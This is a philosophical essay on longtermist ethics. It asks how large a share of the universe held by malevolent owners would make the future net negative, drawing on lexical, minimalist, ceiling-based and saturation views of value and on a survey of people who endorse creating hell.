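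The argument is a serious problem for lexical views, but it shows only that w is finite. Multiplying by five at each step gives 5⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰ ordinary headaches, a number with nearly 70,000 digits, and a universe with 10²² stars could not hold enough happy people to make up for them all. If the units of pain simply added up, 1,000 ordinary headaches would be enough. We can't tell from the steps which figure is closer to the truth, so the break-even share could be substantial or too small to matter.

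Crisp compares agony to baldness. We can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing which lost hair made the difference. Bentham's Bulldog anticipates this reply and objects that if no trade in the chain fails, then every trade is acceptable, and so is the whole chain. Crisp's comparison makes it reasonable not to know where the threshold is, but a lexical view still requires one of the trades to fail.

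Tomasik suggests a less arbitrary threshold: the point where a person enduring pain for a later reward would press "stop" rather than "continue". This gives the threshold a meaning, though its position would vary between people and with how much they care about the reward. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that most people already accept one such threshold. A very slightly bad experience differs only slightly from a neutral one, yet no number of neutral experiences is as bad. The analogy is imperfect because milder pains, unlike neutral experiences, do add up.

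A threshold also causes trouble when one compares suffering with suffering. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* presents a dilemma. If the threshold applies to the intensity of each person's suffering, any number of people suffering just below it is better than one person suffering just above it. If it applies to the total amount of suffering, then when the total is just below the threshold, preventing someone from stepping on a Lego brick matters more than any amount of joy. Whether a small pain is worth a treat could then depend on whether someone in a distant galaxy broke a leg.

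In a divided universe, the first kind of threshold can make m* change abruptly. Suppose w is 1 for all suffering below the threshold. If malevolent owners keep every victim just below it, m* is 50%. If one owner makes a single victim's suffering slightly worse, so that it crosses the threshold, m* falls to zero.

Lexical views don't need a jump of this kind. As Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, points out, one can hold them without abrupt breaks. Let x be the severity of some suffering as a fraction of the threshold, and let

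w = 1 / (1 − x).

At 90% of the threshold, w is 10 and m* is about 9%. At 99%, w is 100 and m* is about 1%, and at 99.99%, m* is about 0.01%. The share now falls smoothly to zero as suffering approaches the threshold. A critic can still ask why enough happiness can outweigh a pain at 99.9999% but no amount can outweigh one at 100%. However, going from an enormous amount of happiness to no sufficient amount is less startling than a drop in m* from 50% to zero.

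### Paradise and a small hell

Critics of these views often describe a paradise with one flaw. In Ord's version, someone in a blissful garden pricks a thumb on a rose thorn, but the pleasure of smelling the rose outweighs the pain. On a lexical view without a threshold, preventing that prick would justify reducing everyone to a bland life of muzak and potatoes. Adding a threshold avoids this result, but the view still implies that an empty universe would have been better than a million galaxies of bliss in which one person suffers beyond the threshold.

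Crisp suspects that status quo bias explains some of our resistance to destroying such a world. Suppose the choice were instead whether to create one, with many billions of lives of excruciating suffering and many billions of excellent ones. Someone who would refuse has less reason to be shocked when others prefer an empty world. The test is fair, and it matches the question of whether a divided future is better than nothing. But it is much easier to refuse a world with comparable numbers of terrible and excellent lives than one with a single victim.

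The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* discusses a related objection, which compares a huge paradise where every life contains a slight bad with a separate world where a much smaller population lives in hell. If only bads count, and many slight bads can outweigh a few terrible ones, the hell is the better world. Vinding answers that a lexical view avoids this result, because no number of slight bads adds up to extreme suffering. He also insists that the slight bad must be a moment that is negative overall, not just a dip from 100 units of pleasure to 90, so the paradise contains a vast number of real, if mild, victims.

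Vinding's main reply is a counterexample to the view that happiness can always outweigh suffering. Suppose everyone in a utopia constantly enjoys 100 units of pleasure, except for one brief moment at 99. On that view, it would be good to add a small population in hell if this raised everyone's weaker moment to 100 and the utopia was large enough. Vinding finds this worse than the original objection, because the utopia had no victims before. Giving suffering a finite extra weight, w, only changes how large the utopia must be. If a hellish life contains ten billion units of suffering, then a gain of one unit each for just over ten billion people would justify adding that life when w is 1, and just over a trillion people would be needed when w is 100.

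Vinding's example closely resembles a universe that is 99% bliss and 1% torment. One difference is that the extra pleasure in his example depends on the hell, so part of our horror may come from the thought of using people. Mogensen makes a similar point about Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. He thinks readers sympathise with the citizens who leave because what happens to the child is wrong, which needn't mean that the city is worse than nothing. He doesn't have the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness no longer depends on the child's misery. In the divided universe, too, the victims' suffering does nothing for the other 99%.

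The second difference is that Vinding's hell brings only a trivial improvement to lives that are already superb. Someone could think the last unit of pleasure matters much less than the first 99, and so reject his trade but accept the divided universe. This distinction isn't possible on a view that simply adds up units.

### When happiness doesn't count at all

Minimalist views go further than lexical ones by holding that a world can only be made better by reducing something bad, such as suffering or unmet needs. Knutsson, who denies that positive welfare exists, concludes that the best population size is zero. On minimalist views, happiness can still be useful if it relieves or prevents suffering, but filling an empty galaxy with hedonium achieves nothing.

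The case for giving suffering more weight than equal happiness starts from the idea that nobody misses out in an empty galaxy. Tomasik says that people who never exist aren't sad about it, and compares the urge to fill the universe with happiness to an urge to fill it with paperclips. Vinding, in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2022), adds that people who speak of happiness "outweighing" suffering rarely explain what this means or what justifies it. Bliss in one galaxy does nothing for a victim in another, so if an absence of happiness is no problem either, it is unclear what the bliss would make up for.

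Vinding used to think that failing to create a happy life must be bad, because death is bad and death means less conscious life. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves. Conscious life also stops when we fall asleep, and we don't consider that a tragedy.

A defender of happiness can answer that happiness "outweighs" suffering when the whole is better than nothing, whether or not the victims are compensated. Minimalists make similar judgements about wholes when they say that two people's agony is worse than one's. Ord's objection is harder for minimalists to answer. Suppose a utopia with no suffering is about to lose nearly all its joy, leaving people with muzak and potatoes but still no suffering. If only suffering counts, it doesn't matter whether anyone prevents this. A minimalist could say that people would miss what they had lost, but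 the loss still seems terrible even if we stipulate that they wouldn't.

If minimalists are right, the formula for the break-even share no longer works, because benign owners can't produce any positive value. Let A be the average suffering per unit of resources that benign owners cause or fail to prevent, and B the suffering that malevolent owners produce. Then

V = −[(1 − m) × A + m × B].

The total can never rise above zero. If A is zero, any suffering in the malevolent share makes the future net negative. If A is above zero, the future is net negative whatever the size of the malevolent share, even if benign owners control everything.

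The same can happen on a lexical view if benign owners allow any agony beyond the threshold, whether through accidents, disease or careless simulations. Even on the version that tolerates up to ten billion tortured lives, each person's risk of such a life would have to stay below about one in 10¹⁸ in a future with 10²⁸ people.

The malevolent share would still matter for how bad the future is. Suppose benign owners produce a millionth as much suffering per star as malevolent owners do. If malevolent owners hold 1% of the stars, they cause about 10,000 times as much suffering as everyone else combined. Benign owners would cause most of the suffering only if the malevolent share fell below about one in a million.

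## How the threshold depends on the way goods and bads are added up

On a linear view, the last galaxy of hedonium adds as much value as the first. Some philosophers think instead that the value of the future has an upper limit, and that a civilisation could get close to it with a small part of the universe. If they are right, most of the benign majority's galaxies add almost nothing, and the break-even share depends on whether the badness of suffering also has a limit.

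### Why the future's value might have a ceiling

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free, living on or near Earth. Suppose someone could exchange this future for a 0.1% chance of an even better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. Intuitively, no future could be good enough to justify this gamble. But on a linear view, a future that uses all 10²² stars equally well is worth 10²² times as much as a utopia around one star, so the gamble is worth about 10¹⁹ times as much as the common-sense utopia.

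Fanaticism, as philosophers use the word, is preferring a tiny chance of something enormous to the certainty of something excellent. A ceiling on how much a future can be worth prevents this. If extinction is worth 0 and no future can be worth more than 1, a gamble between success and extinction can't be worth more than its chance of success, so a guaranteed future worth 0.5 is better than any such gamble with less than a 50% chance of success.

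A ceiling also has a drawback, which Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) illustrates with a series of trades. The first exchanges a guarantee of something very good for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything at all is about 2 in 10²². Anyone who accepts a ceiling has to refuse a trade at some point, even though it looks much like the one before. One could instead keep the linear view and say that taking such gambles is wrong, but the view would still imply hoping that someone else takes them, which would be strange.

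### Two ways to apply the ceiling

Let g be the amount of goods in a future and b the amount of bads, in units that cancel one for one on a linear view. Let v be a curve that rises from zero towards a ceiling. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare two ways of using such a curve in *No Easy Eutopia*, which forms part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025):

- Separate aggregation: v(g) + v(−b)
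- Joint aggregation: v(g − b)

The first method applies the curve to goods and bads separately and then adds the results. The second subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the curve to the difference.

Suppose x star systems of goods have value v(x) = 1 − 2^(−x). One star system is then worth 0.5, half the upper limit of 1, and ten are worth 99.9% of that limit. For now, assume bads mirror this curve, so that one star system of bads is worth −0.5.

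Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a choice between 10 units of goods with 1 unit of bads, and 5 units of goods with no bads. On this curve, the 5 units of goods are worth 0.97 by either method. The mixture is worth about 0.5 (0.999 − 0.5) under separate aggregation and v(9) = 0.998 under joint aggregation. So the mixture is worse than the 5 units of goods under separate aggregation but better under joint aggregation.

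The disagreement is larger in a universe with 10²² stars. Suppose every star system but one is full of goods. Under separate aggregation, the goods are worth almost exactly 1, the single bad system subtracts 0.5, and the total is just under 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a mostly great future as one worth more than half as much as the best feasible future, so one bad star system in 10²² is enough to prevent it. The same fraction of the world's wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

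A future worth 0.5 is still far better than nothing, so this is not the break-even share. Whether more bads would make the future net negative depends on the shape of the curve below zero.

### What decides the sign

If the floor mirrors the ceiling, the total is 2^(−b) − 2^(−g). Two bad star systems reduce it to 0.25, and ten reduce it to about 0.001. More bad systems bring it closer to zero, but it stays positive as long as there are more goods than bads. The break-even share is therefore still 1 / (1 + R), as on a linear view, but the total is so close to zero that its sign hardly matters. If malevolent owners hold 1% of the stars and R is 1, the total is positive by about 2^(−10²⁰). If R is 1,000, the total is negative by a similarly tiny amount.

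If there is no floor and every bad star system subtracts 0.5, two of them cancel all the happiness in the universe, and a third makes the future net negative. The break-even share is 2 in 10²². With a malevolent share of 1%, the total is about −5 × 10¹⁹, on a scale where the best possible future is +1. Forethought draws the same general conclusion that if value has a ceiling but no floor, and some groups use their resources to produce bads, the future is probably negative overall.

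When there is plenty of both goods and bads, the total approaches the ceiling plus the floor, which is zero only if the two are equal in size. In the table, R is 1 and the curve for bads is multiplied by different amounts.

| Floor, with a ceiling of +1 | When the future becomes net negative |
|---|---|
| −0.99 | when benign owners hold fewer than seven stars |
| −1 | when malevolent owners hold more than half the stars |
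| −1.01 | when malevolent owners hold seven stars |
| −2 | when malevolent owners hold two stars |
| None, at 0.5 per star | when malevolent owners hold three stars |

Making the floor 1% deeper thus moves the break-even point from half the universe to about seven stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject floors much shallower than the ceiling because of what they imply when someone keeps adding a mixture of many bads and a few goods to an empty universe. At first this makes things worse, but once the bads are near their floor, adding more of the same mixture makes things better.

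When the floor is deeper than the ceiling, or there is no floor, the result depends on the number of stars that malevolent owners control rather than on their share. If ships could reach only a thousandth as many stars, the break-even share would be a thousand times larger. Benign owners can't raise the break-even share by producing happiness more efficiently, as they could on a linear view, because even 0.1% of what 10²² stars could produce is far more than enough to reach the ceiling.

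A higher ceiling would make separate aggregation less extreme. If it took a galaxy of goods to get halfway to the ceiling, and each galaxy of bads subtracted 0.5, then two galaxies of bads out of 20 billion would cancel everything good. The break-even share would be 1% only if getting halfway took about 100 million galaxies. But then a utopia around one star would be worth almost nothing, and the ceiling would no longer fit the intuition that motivated it.

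### Whether separate aggregation is too sensitive to bads

Forethought considers separate aggregation the more natural way to apply a ceiling. Someone can think that the trillionth happy planet adds less value than the first without thinking that happiness elsewhere changes how bad a torture chamber is. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that a life of unbearable suffering should never count for less because many other people exist.

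Parfit also considered what follows if goods have a ceiling within each period of history and bads have none. He imagined an enormous population in which nearly everyone is far better off than people today, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this view, the outcome is very bad if all these people live in the same century, but very good if the same lives are spread over ten billion centuries. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

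Applying the ceiling to all of history at once would avoid the odd difference between space and time. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that this leads to another absurd conclusion, that enough copies of a good population are bad overall. On the curve above, with no floor, a region with 99 good star systems and one bad one is worth +0.5. Two such regions are worth zero, and three are worth −0.5. Someone living in the first region who thought it worth having would have to regret the discovery of two more just like it.

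Parfit's solution was to give up the ceiling and hold that the value of additional good lives never diminishes. That restores the linear formula for goods, at least if nothing else matters. But it also makes it harder to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough number of lives barely worth living would be better than many excellent ones.

### Joint aggregation and scale-tipping

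Under joint aggregation, the future is good whenever goods exceed bads, because v(g − b) has the same sign as g − b. The break-even share is therefore 1 / (1 + R), with or without a floor. If R is 1 and malevolent owners hold 1% of the stars, the future counts as almost exactly as good as the best possible one, even though 10²⁰ star systems are full of torment. People who think this gives the torment too little weight have a reason to prefer separate aggregation.

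Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a different problem, which they call scale-tipping. Suppose N units of goods make up for one unit of bads. A future with a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods is then worth zero. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star raises the total to 0.5 on the curve above. It is strange that one more happy star system could turn a future no better than extinction into one that is half as good as the best possible one, while a million galaxies of suffering remain.

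On a linear view, a single star can also turn the future's total value from negative to positive, but it changes that total by only about one part in 10²² of the best possible value. Joint aggregation and a low ceiling together produce scale-tipping by making the curve steep near zero and flat almost everywhere else.

Without a floor, joint aggregation also lets a small risk dominate the expected value. Suppose that R is 1 and that malevolent owners will almost certainly hold 1% of the stars, but have a one-in-a-million chance of holding 60%. The likely future is worth about +1. In the unlikely one, bads exceed goods by 2 × 10²¹ star systems, which lowers the value by 10²¹ if each excess system subtracts 0.5. The expected value is therefore about −10¹⁵. On a linear view, the same odds give an expected value of about +0.98, on a scale where the best future is +1. So people who hold these two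 views can agree on the break-even share and still disagree about whether a gamble is worth taking. Forethought estimates that on a view with a low ceiling and no floor, even a chance of about one in 10²² that someone fills the universe with bads would make the expected value of humanity's survival negative.

### Whether bads have a floor

A floor would prevent this, but it is hard to defend. Under separate aggregation, a universe with a hundred star systems of torment and no happiness is already within 2^(−100) of a floor at −1. Filling a billion more galaxies with torment would then be an improvement if it also created one happy village. Under joint aggregation, a coin flip between any amount of extra torment and just enough happiness to bring the total to zero would improve the same universe. The extra torment would lower the universe's value by almost nothing, while the happiness would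 raise it by almost 1.

Forethought asks readers to imagine a hell that uses all the solar system's resources. A new technology might bring it to a painless end or make it ten times larger. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If value has a floor at −1, a chance of about 50% is enough. If the hell already fills ten star systems, a chance of one in a thousand is enough, because making it ten times larger hardly changes its value. Using the technology at those odds seems much too reckless with the victims' suffering.

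Without a floor, however, fanaticism returns on the negative side. For any amount of certain suffering, there is some larger amount that would be worse even at a one-in-a-trillion chance, with a blissful future otherwise. The universe's finite size limits this in practice, but 10²² stars leave plenty of room for it. Anyone who judges gambles by their expected value has to accept either this or a floor.

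### A ceiling on the value of the whole universe

So far, the ceiling has applied to what humanity and its successors add. It seems more natural to apply it to everything that exists, including aliens beyond our reach. The whole universe may be vastly larger than the part we can affect, in which case our actions would move its total value along only a small stretch of the curve, and a small stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that this kind of ceiling would make almost no practical difference, and that we could treat value as linear.

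Suppose the rest of the universe contains 10²⁸ star systems of goods, a million times as many as we could fill, and value follows the curve x / (x + 1). Filling half of our 10²² star systems with happiness then adds half as much value as filling all of them, to within about one part in two million. This holds only if the curve bends slowly at that point. On the earlier curve, 1 − 2^(−x), each extra star system of goods adds half as much value as the one before, however many already exist, so the first few we filled would still provide nearly all the value we could add.

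Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove related results for several theories that don't simply add up welfare. One is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by its average welfare. Suppose a trillion people exist whatever we do, with an average welfare of 5. Adding a thousand people with a welfare of 7 raises the average about a thousand times as much as adding one. In practice, the theory then adds up how far each new person's welfare is above or below 5.

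Even if value is nearly linear, bads may carry much more weight than goods. Forethought notes that someone who accepts a ceiling of this kind would care much more about losses than gains. Under separate aggregation with no floor, in the example with 10²⁸ star systems of goods elsewhere, filling our stars with happiness would add only about 10⁻³⁴, while a single star system of bads would still subtract 0.5. The linear formula applies, but with a moral weight so large that the break-even share is effectively zero. If there were a floor that matched the ceiling, and equal amounts of goods and bads elsewhere, the weights would be equal and the break-even share would again be 1 / (1 + R).

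Measuring only the difference humanity makes avoids this dependence on distant aliens, but it can favour the option with worse prospects for the universe as a whole. Suppose a fair coin has determined whether the rest of the universe is worth 0 or 5 units. Option A adds 5 units either way, for a total of 5 or 10. Option B adds 11 units in the first case and 1 in the second, for a total of 11 or 6. B has the better prospects overall, since its higher total beats A's (11 against 10) and so does its lower total (6 against 5). But if a contribution of x units is valued at 1 − 2^(−x), A's contribution is worth 0.97 and B's averages only 0.75, so this method favours A.

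### Uncertainty about how to add up

If someone thinks the linear view and separate aggregation without a floor are equally likely, their break-even share depends on how they compare the two views' scales of value, as it does for uncertainty about w. If the best possible future is worth 1 on both views, the average value across the two views reaches zero at four bad star systems. If instead a unit of bads is equally bad on both views, the break-even share is about a third when R is 1, because bads count in full and goods count for about half.

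The second comparison is easier to defend. Forethought thinks it plausible to match the two views on bads, because both treat bads linearly and agree about every choice that involves only bads. The first comparison also depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the first comparison would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight when judging acts of a known size, which seems absurd.

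### The saturation view

The saturation view, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, bases the ceiling instead on the limited variety of possible experiences. It arranges kinds of experience on a landscape, with similar ones close together. Each happy experience adds value at its own spot and in a small area around it, and further near-copies add less and less. The value of a world is the total value of its good experiences minus the total disvalue of its bad ones, so this version of the view is a form of separate aggregation.

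Forethought illustrates the view with a landscape of nine cells, each of which can contribute almost 1. A universe filled with copies of one blissful life can add value in at most six cells, so it is worth less than 6. A varied universe can approach 9. If bads work the same way, variety can matter more than the size of the malevolent share. Suppose benign owners make identical hedonium and malevolent owners, with 1% of the stars, produce every kind of torment. With enough resources on both sides, the total approaches 6 − 9 = −3. If the happiness were varied and the torment uniform, the total would approach +3, even if malevolent owners held 99% of the stars.

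Forethought considers three ways to treat bads and has not settled on one. The first counts them linearly with no limit, so the break-even share could be tiny once goods are close to their ceiling. The second gives bads the same kind of limit as goods, as in the nine-cell example. The third gives bads a larger limit than goods, so that no amount of happiness could make up for a sufficiently large and varied population of suffering lives. This resembles a lexical view, except that the threshold depends on the amount and variety of suffering rather than on how severe any one person's suffering is.

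The choice depends partly on whether a hell with many kinds of torture is worse than one in which everyone suffers the same torture. MacAskill leans weakly towards thinking it is, but regards the question as open. In *The Saturation View some responses*, he describes a variant with many types of good experience but only one type of bad, on which the variety of tortures makes no difference.

Views that limit how bad suffering can be face what Forethought calls the cheap suffering problem. If enough similar suffering already exists, adding a vast amount more along with one barely happy life can be better than doing nothing. Forethought considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against the saturation view, but notes that any view with a floor on value has similar implications if one also maximises expected value.

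The value of variety is controversial even among happy lives. *The Reified Referent*, a post on the EA Forum, describes two people in sealed rooms. In one world, both eat a wonderful meal. In the other, one has an equally pleasant massage instead. On the saturation view, the second world is better, although nobody in it is better off. MacAskill replies to this kind of objection that most people would want variety within their own lives, even if they could never get bored. The objection seems stronger when applied to suffering, because a victim's agony is no less bad for them if someone in another galaxy has already felt the same.

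How much this changes the break-even share depends on how nearly a settled universe would fill the landscape. MacAskill expects that filling it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, and he prefers a version of the view in which value grows almost linearly until near-copies become extremely numerous. If the owners created enough variety, they might then never get near the ceiling, and the linear formula would be roughly right. But if they filled 10²² stars with copies of one perfect moment, they would reach the limit for that kind of experience early, and most of their stars would add almost no value to weigh against the malevolent share.

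## What malevolent and benign owners would do with their resources

Hedonium and dolorium are limits, and both benign and malevolent owners may fall far short of them, because most of what people might want from a galaxy is neither. If value is again linear and the production ratio, p, and the moral weight, w, are both 1, then the harm ratio, R, equals the use ratio, u, and depends only on how close each side comes to its limit.

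### How little ordinary good uses may achieve

The common-sense utopia described earlier has 100 billion very happy people living around one star. A human body uses about 100 watts, so together they use 10¹³ watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. An owner who could use all of that power to run equally happy minds, at 100 watts each, would have 40 trillion times as many. So common-sense utopia reaches at most one part in 40 trillion of the happiness its star could support, and less if happy minds can run on less energy than ours.

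Forethought expects gaps like this to be normal because value per unit of resources is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that the best uses of a star are far better than almost all the others. Wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes follow distributions of this kind, but these are only analogies. A better reason is that there are astronomically many things to do with a star, and on a linear view some single arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit. The best arrangement might be the size of a planet and last for ages, or it might be a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Forethought suspects that the vast majority of possible uses are worth essentially nothing.

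The value of different uses can have a heavy tail if it is the product of several scores between 0 and 1, for such things as happiness, freedom and variety. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02 because of the 0.03. If every score is random, the expected product is about 3% of the maximum with five scores and 0.1% with ten.

If benign owners leave the scores to chance and malevolent owners get every factor right, u is 32 with five factors and the break-even share is 3%. With ten factors, the break-even share is 0.1%. If malevolent owners also leave the scores to chance, u is 1 however many factors there are. A heavy tail therefore lowers the break-even share only if malevolent owners are better than benign ones at getting the factors right.

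Forethought adds that uncertainty about whether the tail is heavy can make it heavy in expectation. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the best use of a star is a million times better than an ordinary happy settlement, and otherwise the two are equal. We know roughly what ordinary happiness is like, so we can fix its value at 1. The best use is then worth about 100,000 in expectation. If malevolent owners make dolorium while benign owners build ordinary settlements, the break-even share is about 0.001%.

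### Why benign owners might not aim at happiness

Owners with far more than they need might use the surplus to do good. People tend to run out of selfish uses for their resources, but they can spend any amount on helping others, so even a weak wish to help could lead a very rich person to spend most of their wealth on it.

Forethought doubts that this will happen for most owners. Some selfish wants have no limit. A person might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or insist on larger works of art than a rival's. Billionaires today own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return, even though another house would presumably make little difference to them. Some selfish wants would still do good, since someone who wants a trillion blissful copies of themselves would create a great deal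 of happiness.

Even owners who simply want good lives may not go nearly as far as making hedonium. The best experiences could be so alien that we couldn't have them and remain ourselves, just as a bat couldn't learn what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People might also prefer not to become pleasure-producing machines, and many would deny that pleasure without friendship or knowledge makes a good life. If they are right, G should include friendship and knowledge too, and making only hedonium would waste resources.

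Benign owners may also cause suffering as a side effect. Suppose they reach 0.1% of the possible happiness, but use 1% of their energy to run digital workers who suffer at 5% of the possible rate. The workers' suffering would cancel half of the happiness. MacAskill is fairly optimistic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), a career advice organisation, he said he expects most future beings to be agents who can control their own circumstances, and noted that human lives have improved since the Industrial Revolution, while the record for animals is much less clear. But software is currently property, and digital workers would control their own circumstances only if their owners let them.

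In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. According to Forethought, he has since raised this to between 5% and 10%. These figures cover everything that might happen, including harm by malevolent owners, so they are only a rough guide to how well benign owners would do. If benign owners reached 1% of the possible happiness and malevolent owners made perfect dolorium, the break-even share would be about 1%. If benign owners reached 5% to 10%, it would be roughly 5% to 9%.

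### A few owners could supply most of the happiness

The heavy tail is also reassuring in one way, because it means that most benign owners don't have to aim at happiness. A common-sense utopia around every one of the 10²² stars would make 10³³ happy people in total. An average galaxy has about 5 × 10¹¹ stars. If those stars were all like the Sun, and one owner used their energy to run equally happy minds at 100 watts each, that single galaxy would hold 2 × 10³⁶ minds, or 2,000 times as many as all the utopias combined. Even if the owner wasted 99% of the energy, the galaxy would hold 20 times as many.

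In a less extreme example, 99% of benign resources produce 0.01% of the happiness they could, and the remaining 1% go to hedonium. The benign average is then about 1% of the possible happiness, nearly all of it from the hedonium. If malevolent owners turn their resources into perfect dolorium, the break-even malevolent share is about 1%. If no benign owners made hedonium, it would be 0.01%.

If everything other than hedonium and dolorium is worth almost nothing per star, the benign majority drops out of the calculation. Let a be the fraction of all resources that becomes hedonium and d the fraction that becomes dolorium. The future is net negative when

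d × p × w > a.

If the benign 99% in the original puzzle mostly build monuments and pleasant towns, the outcome may depend on the malevolent 1% and the few per cent who want as much happiness as possible. With p and w at 1, the larger of these two minorities determines whether the total value is positive or negative.

It is hard to guess how many such people there will be. Very few people today have any use for a distant galaxy, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people who always want more resources as among people in general. If most people only wanted a good life in the Milky Way, a small minority could have nearly all the other 20 billion galaxies with almost no loss to anyone. But great wealth may give many more people a use for distant galaxies, and a sadist who wanted unlimited suffering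 would also want the unclaimed ones.

Owners who want to create the most happiness may not know how. Two classical utilitarians could disagree about which brains or machines feel the most pleasure per joule, and if value per joule is heavy-tailed across designs, a near miss may lose most of the value. Only resources that go to something close to the right design count towards a. The makers of dolorium face the same difficulty, since a machine that appears to suffer may feel nothing.

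### Whether a sadist would want dolorium

An owner would want dolorium only if they cared about the amount of suffering and almost nothing else. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill calls such people "effective sadists", who love suffering as an ideal and want to produce as much of it as they can.

Ordinary sadism looks different. The Roman elites MacAskill mentions went to the Colosseum to watch people fight to the death, and watching was much of the appeal. Someone with their tastes would want victims with faces and voices, and perhaps particular people, such as a rival or a former boss. A sadist of this kind could find dolorium boring, since it might be a warehouse of hardware running very simple minds.

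A sadist who has to watch the suffering would also run out of time long before running out of stars. An owner with 1% of the universe has 10²⁰ stars, but someone who watched a new victim every second for ten billion years would see only about 3 × 10¹⁷ victims. Keeping all of them in agony throughout, at 100 watts each, would use less than a ten-millionth of the Sun's output. About three million common-sense utopias would have as many happy inhabitants as there would be victims. So a malevolent share of 1% could do very little harm for its size.

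This limit disappears if the sadist is content to know that the suffering exists. Buhler's definition of sadism doesn't require the sadist to watch, and an owner who wants to watch could make copies of themselves to do so. A preference for human victims also does little to limit the relative harm if benign owners are inefficient as well. A star that powers only emulated humans in agony, again at 100 watts each, would support as many victims as there are happy people in 40 trillion common-sense utopias.

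We have no good evidence about which kind of sadist is more common.

### How many people say they want a hell

Retributivists may have less need to watch, since they want the guilty to get what they deserve. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and colleagues report a survey meant to measure how far people take this wish. They questioned 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the responses of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria.

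Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. On the same scale, they rated their agreement that the world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and that they would create such a system if they could. They also said how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what proportion of all people deserve it forever.

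Althaus and colleagues counted only respondents who agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" for the duration, and said at least 1% of people deserve this.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system of endless pain | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

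The wish to create hell doesn't depend on religion alone, because most people in the UK and China are atheists or agnostics. It also isn't confined to sadists, since its correlation with a measure of sadism was fairly weak, at 0.25. Its correlations with several signs of ideological fanaticism were between 0.26 and 0.37.

Careless answers probably don't explain the whole result. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement about hell and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", so they would qualify about 4% of the time. But someone who always picked the last option would qualify every time, and attention checks don't catch everyone. Althaus and colleagues also warn that their online samples don't represent whole countries, that translation may have changed the meaning of some questions, and that many participants contradicted themselves.

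A bigger problem is that participants could agree with the statement without giving up any resources to create the hell. The question about proportions may also have misled people. A participant thinking of a few thousand war criminals would have to answer with less than a ten-thousandth of 1%. On a scale from 0% to 100%, many people may have chosen 1% because it looked like "hardly anyone". The survey gives some reason to think that a wish for endless punishment is common, but it can't show how many people would act on it or how many victims they would want.

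### Punishing one per cent of humanity

A little over 8 billion people are alive today, and 1% of them is about 80 million. Tormenting that many people would be a worse atrocity than any in history, but it would be very small on a cosmic scale. At 100 watts each, they would use 8 billion watts, roughly the output of eight large power stations. A common-sense utopia around a single star would have 1,250 happy people for every victim. If each victim suffers as intensely as each happy person enjoys life, that utopia outweighs the hell unless suffering counts for more than 1,250 times as much as happiness.

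More than half of the survey participants thought that at least 1% of people deserve endless pain, and a quarter said at least 7%. Punishing even everyone who has ever lived, perhaps 100 billion people, would need only a tiny fraction of one star's energy. If the punishers copied only the 80 million people who make up 1% of today's population, they would need about 5 × 10³⁶ copies of each to use up 10²⁰ stars.

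Malevolent owners may not want to create copies of their victims. Someone who believes that suffering should fit the offence has no reason to punish the same offender a trillion times, and a newly made mind hasn't done anything to be punished for. Hatred of a group usually leads people to want fewer of its members. The Nazis, for example, tried to exterminate the people they hated.

Two kinds of punisher could still use a whole galaxy. The first wants punishment to last literally forever. If these punishers could store all the energy the Sun emits in its lifetime, they could keep 80 million victims in agony for about 5 × 10²⁶ years, and each additional star would add more time. The number of victims would then no longer limit the total suffering, because the punishers could eventually use all their energy to cause it.

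The other believes that a fixed proportion of everyone who ever lives belongs in hell, so the number of victims grows with the population. The value of the territory depends heavily on that proportion. If 1% of its people are in torment and the other 99% are as happy as the victims are miserable, the territory is worth 98% as much as one where everyone is that happy. Althaus and colleagues cite two hadiths, reports of the Prophet Muhammad's sayings, that say people in hell will outnumber those in paradise by about 100 or 1,000 to one. At 100 to one, the territory is about as bad as an all-happy one would be good.

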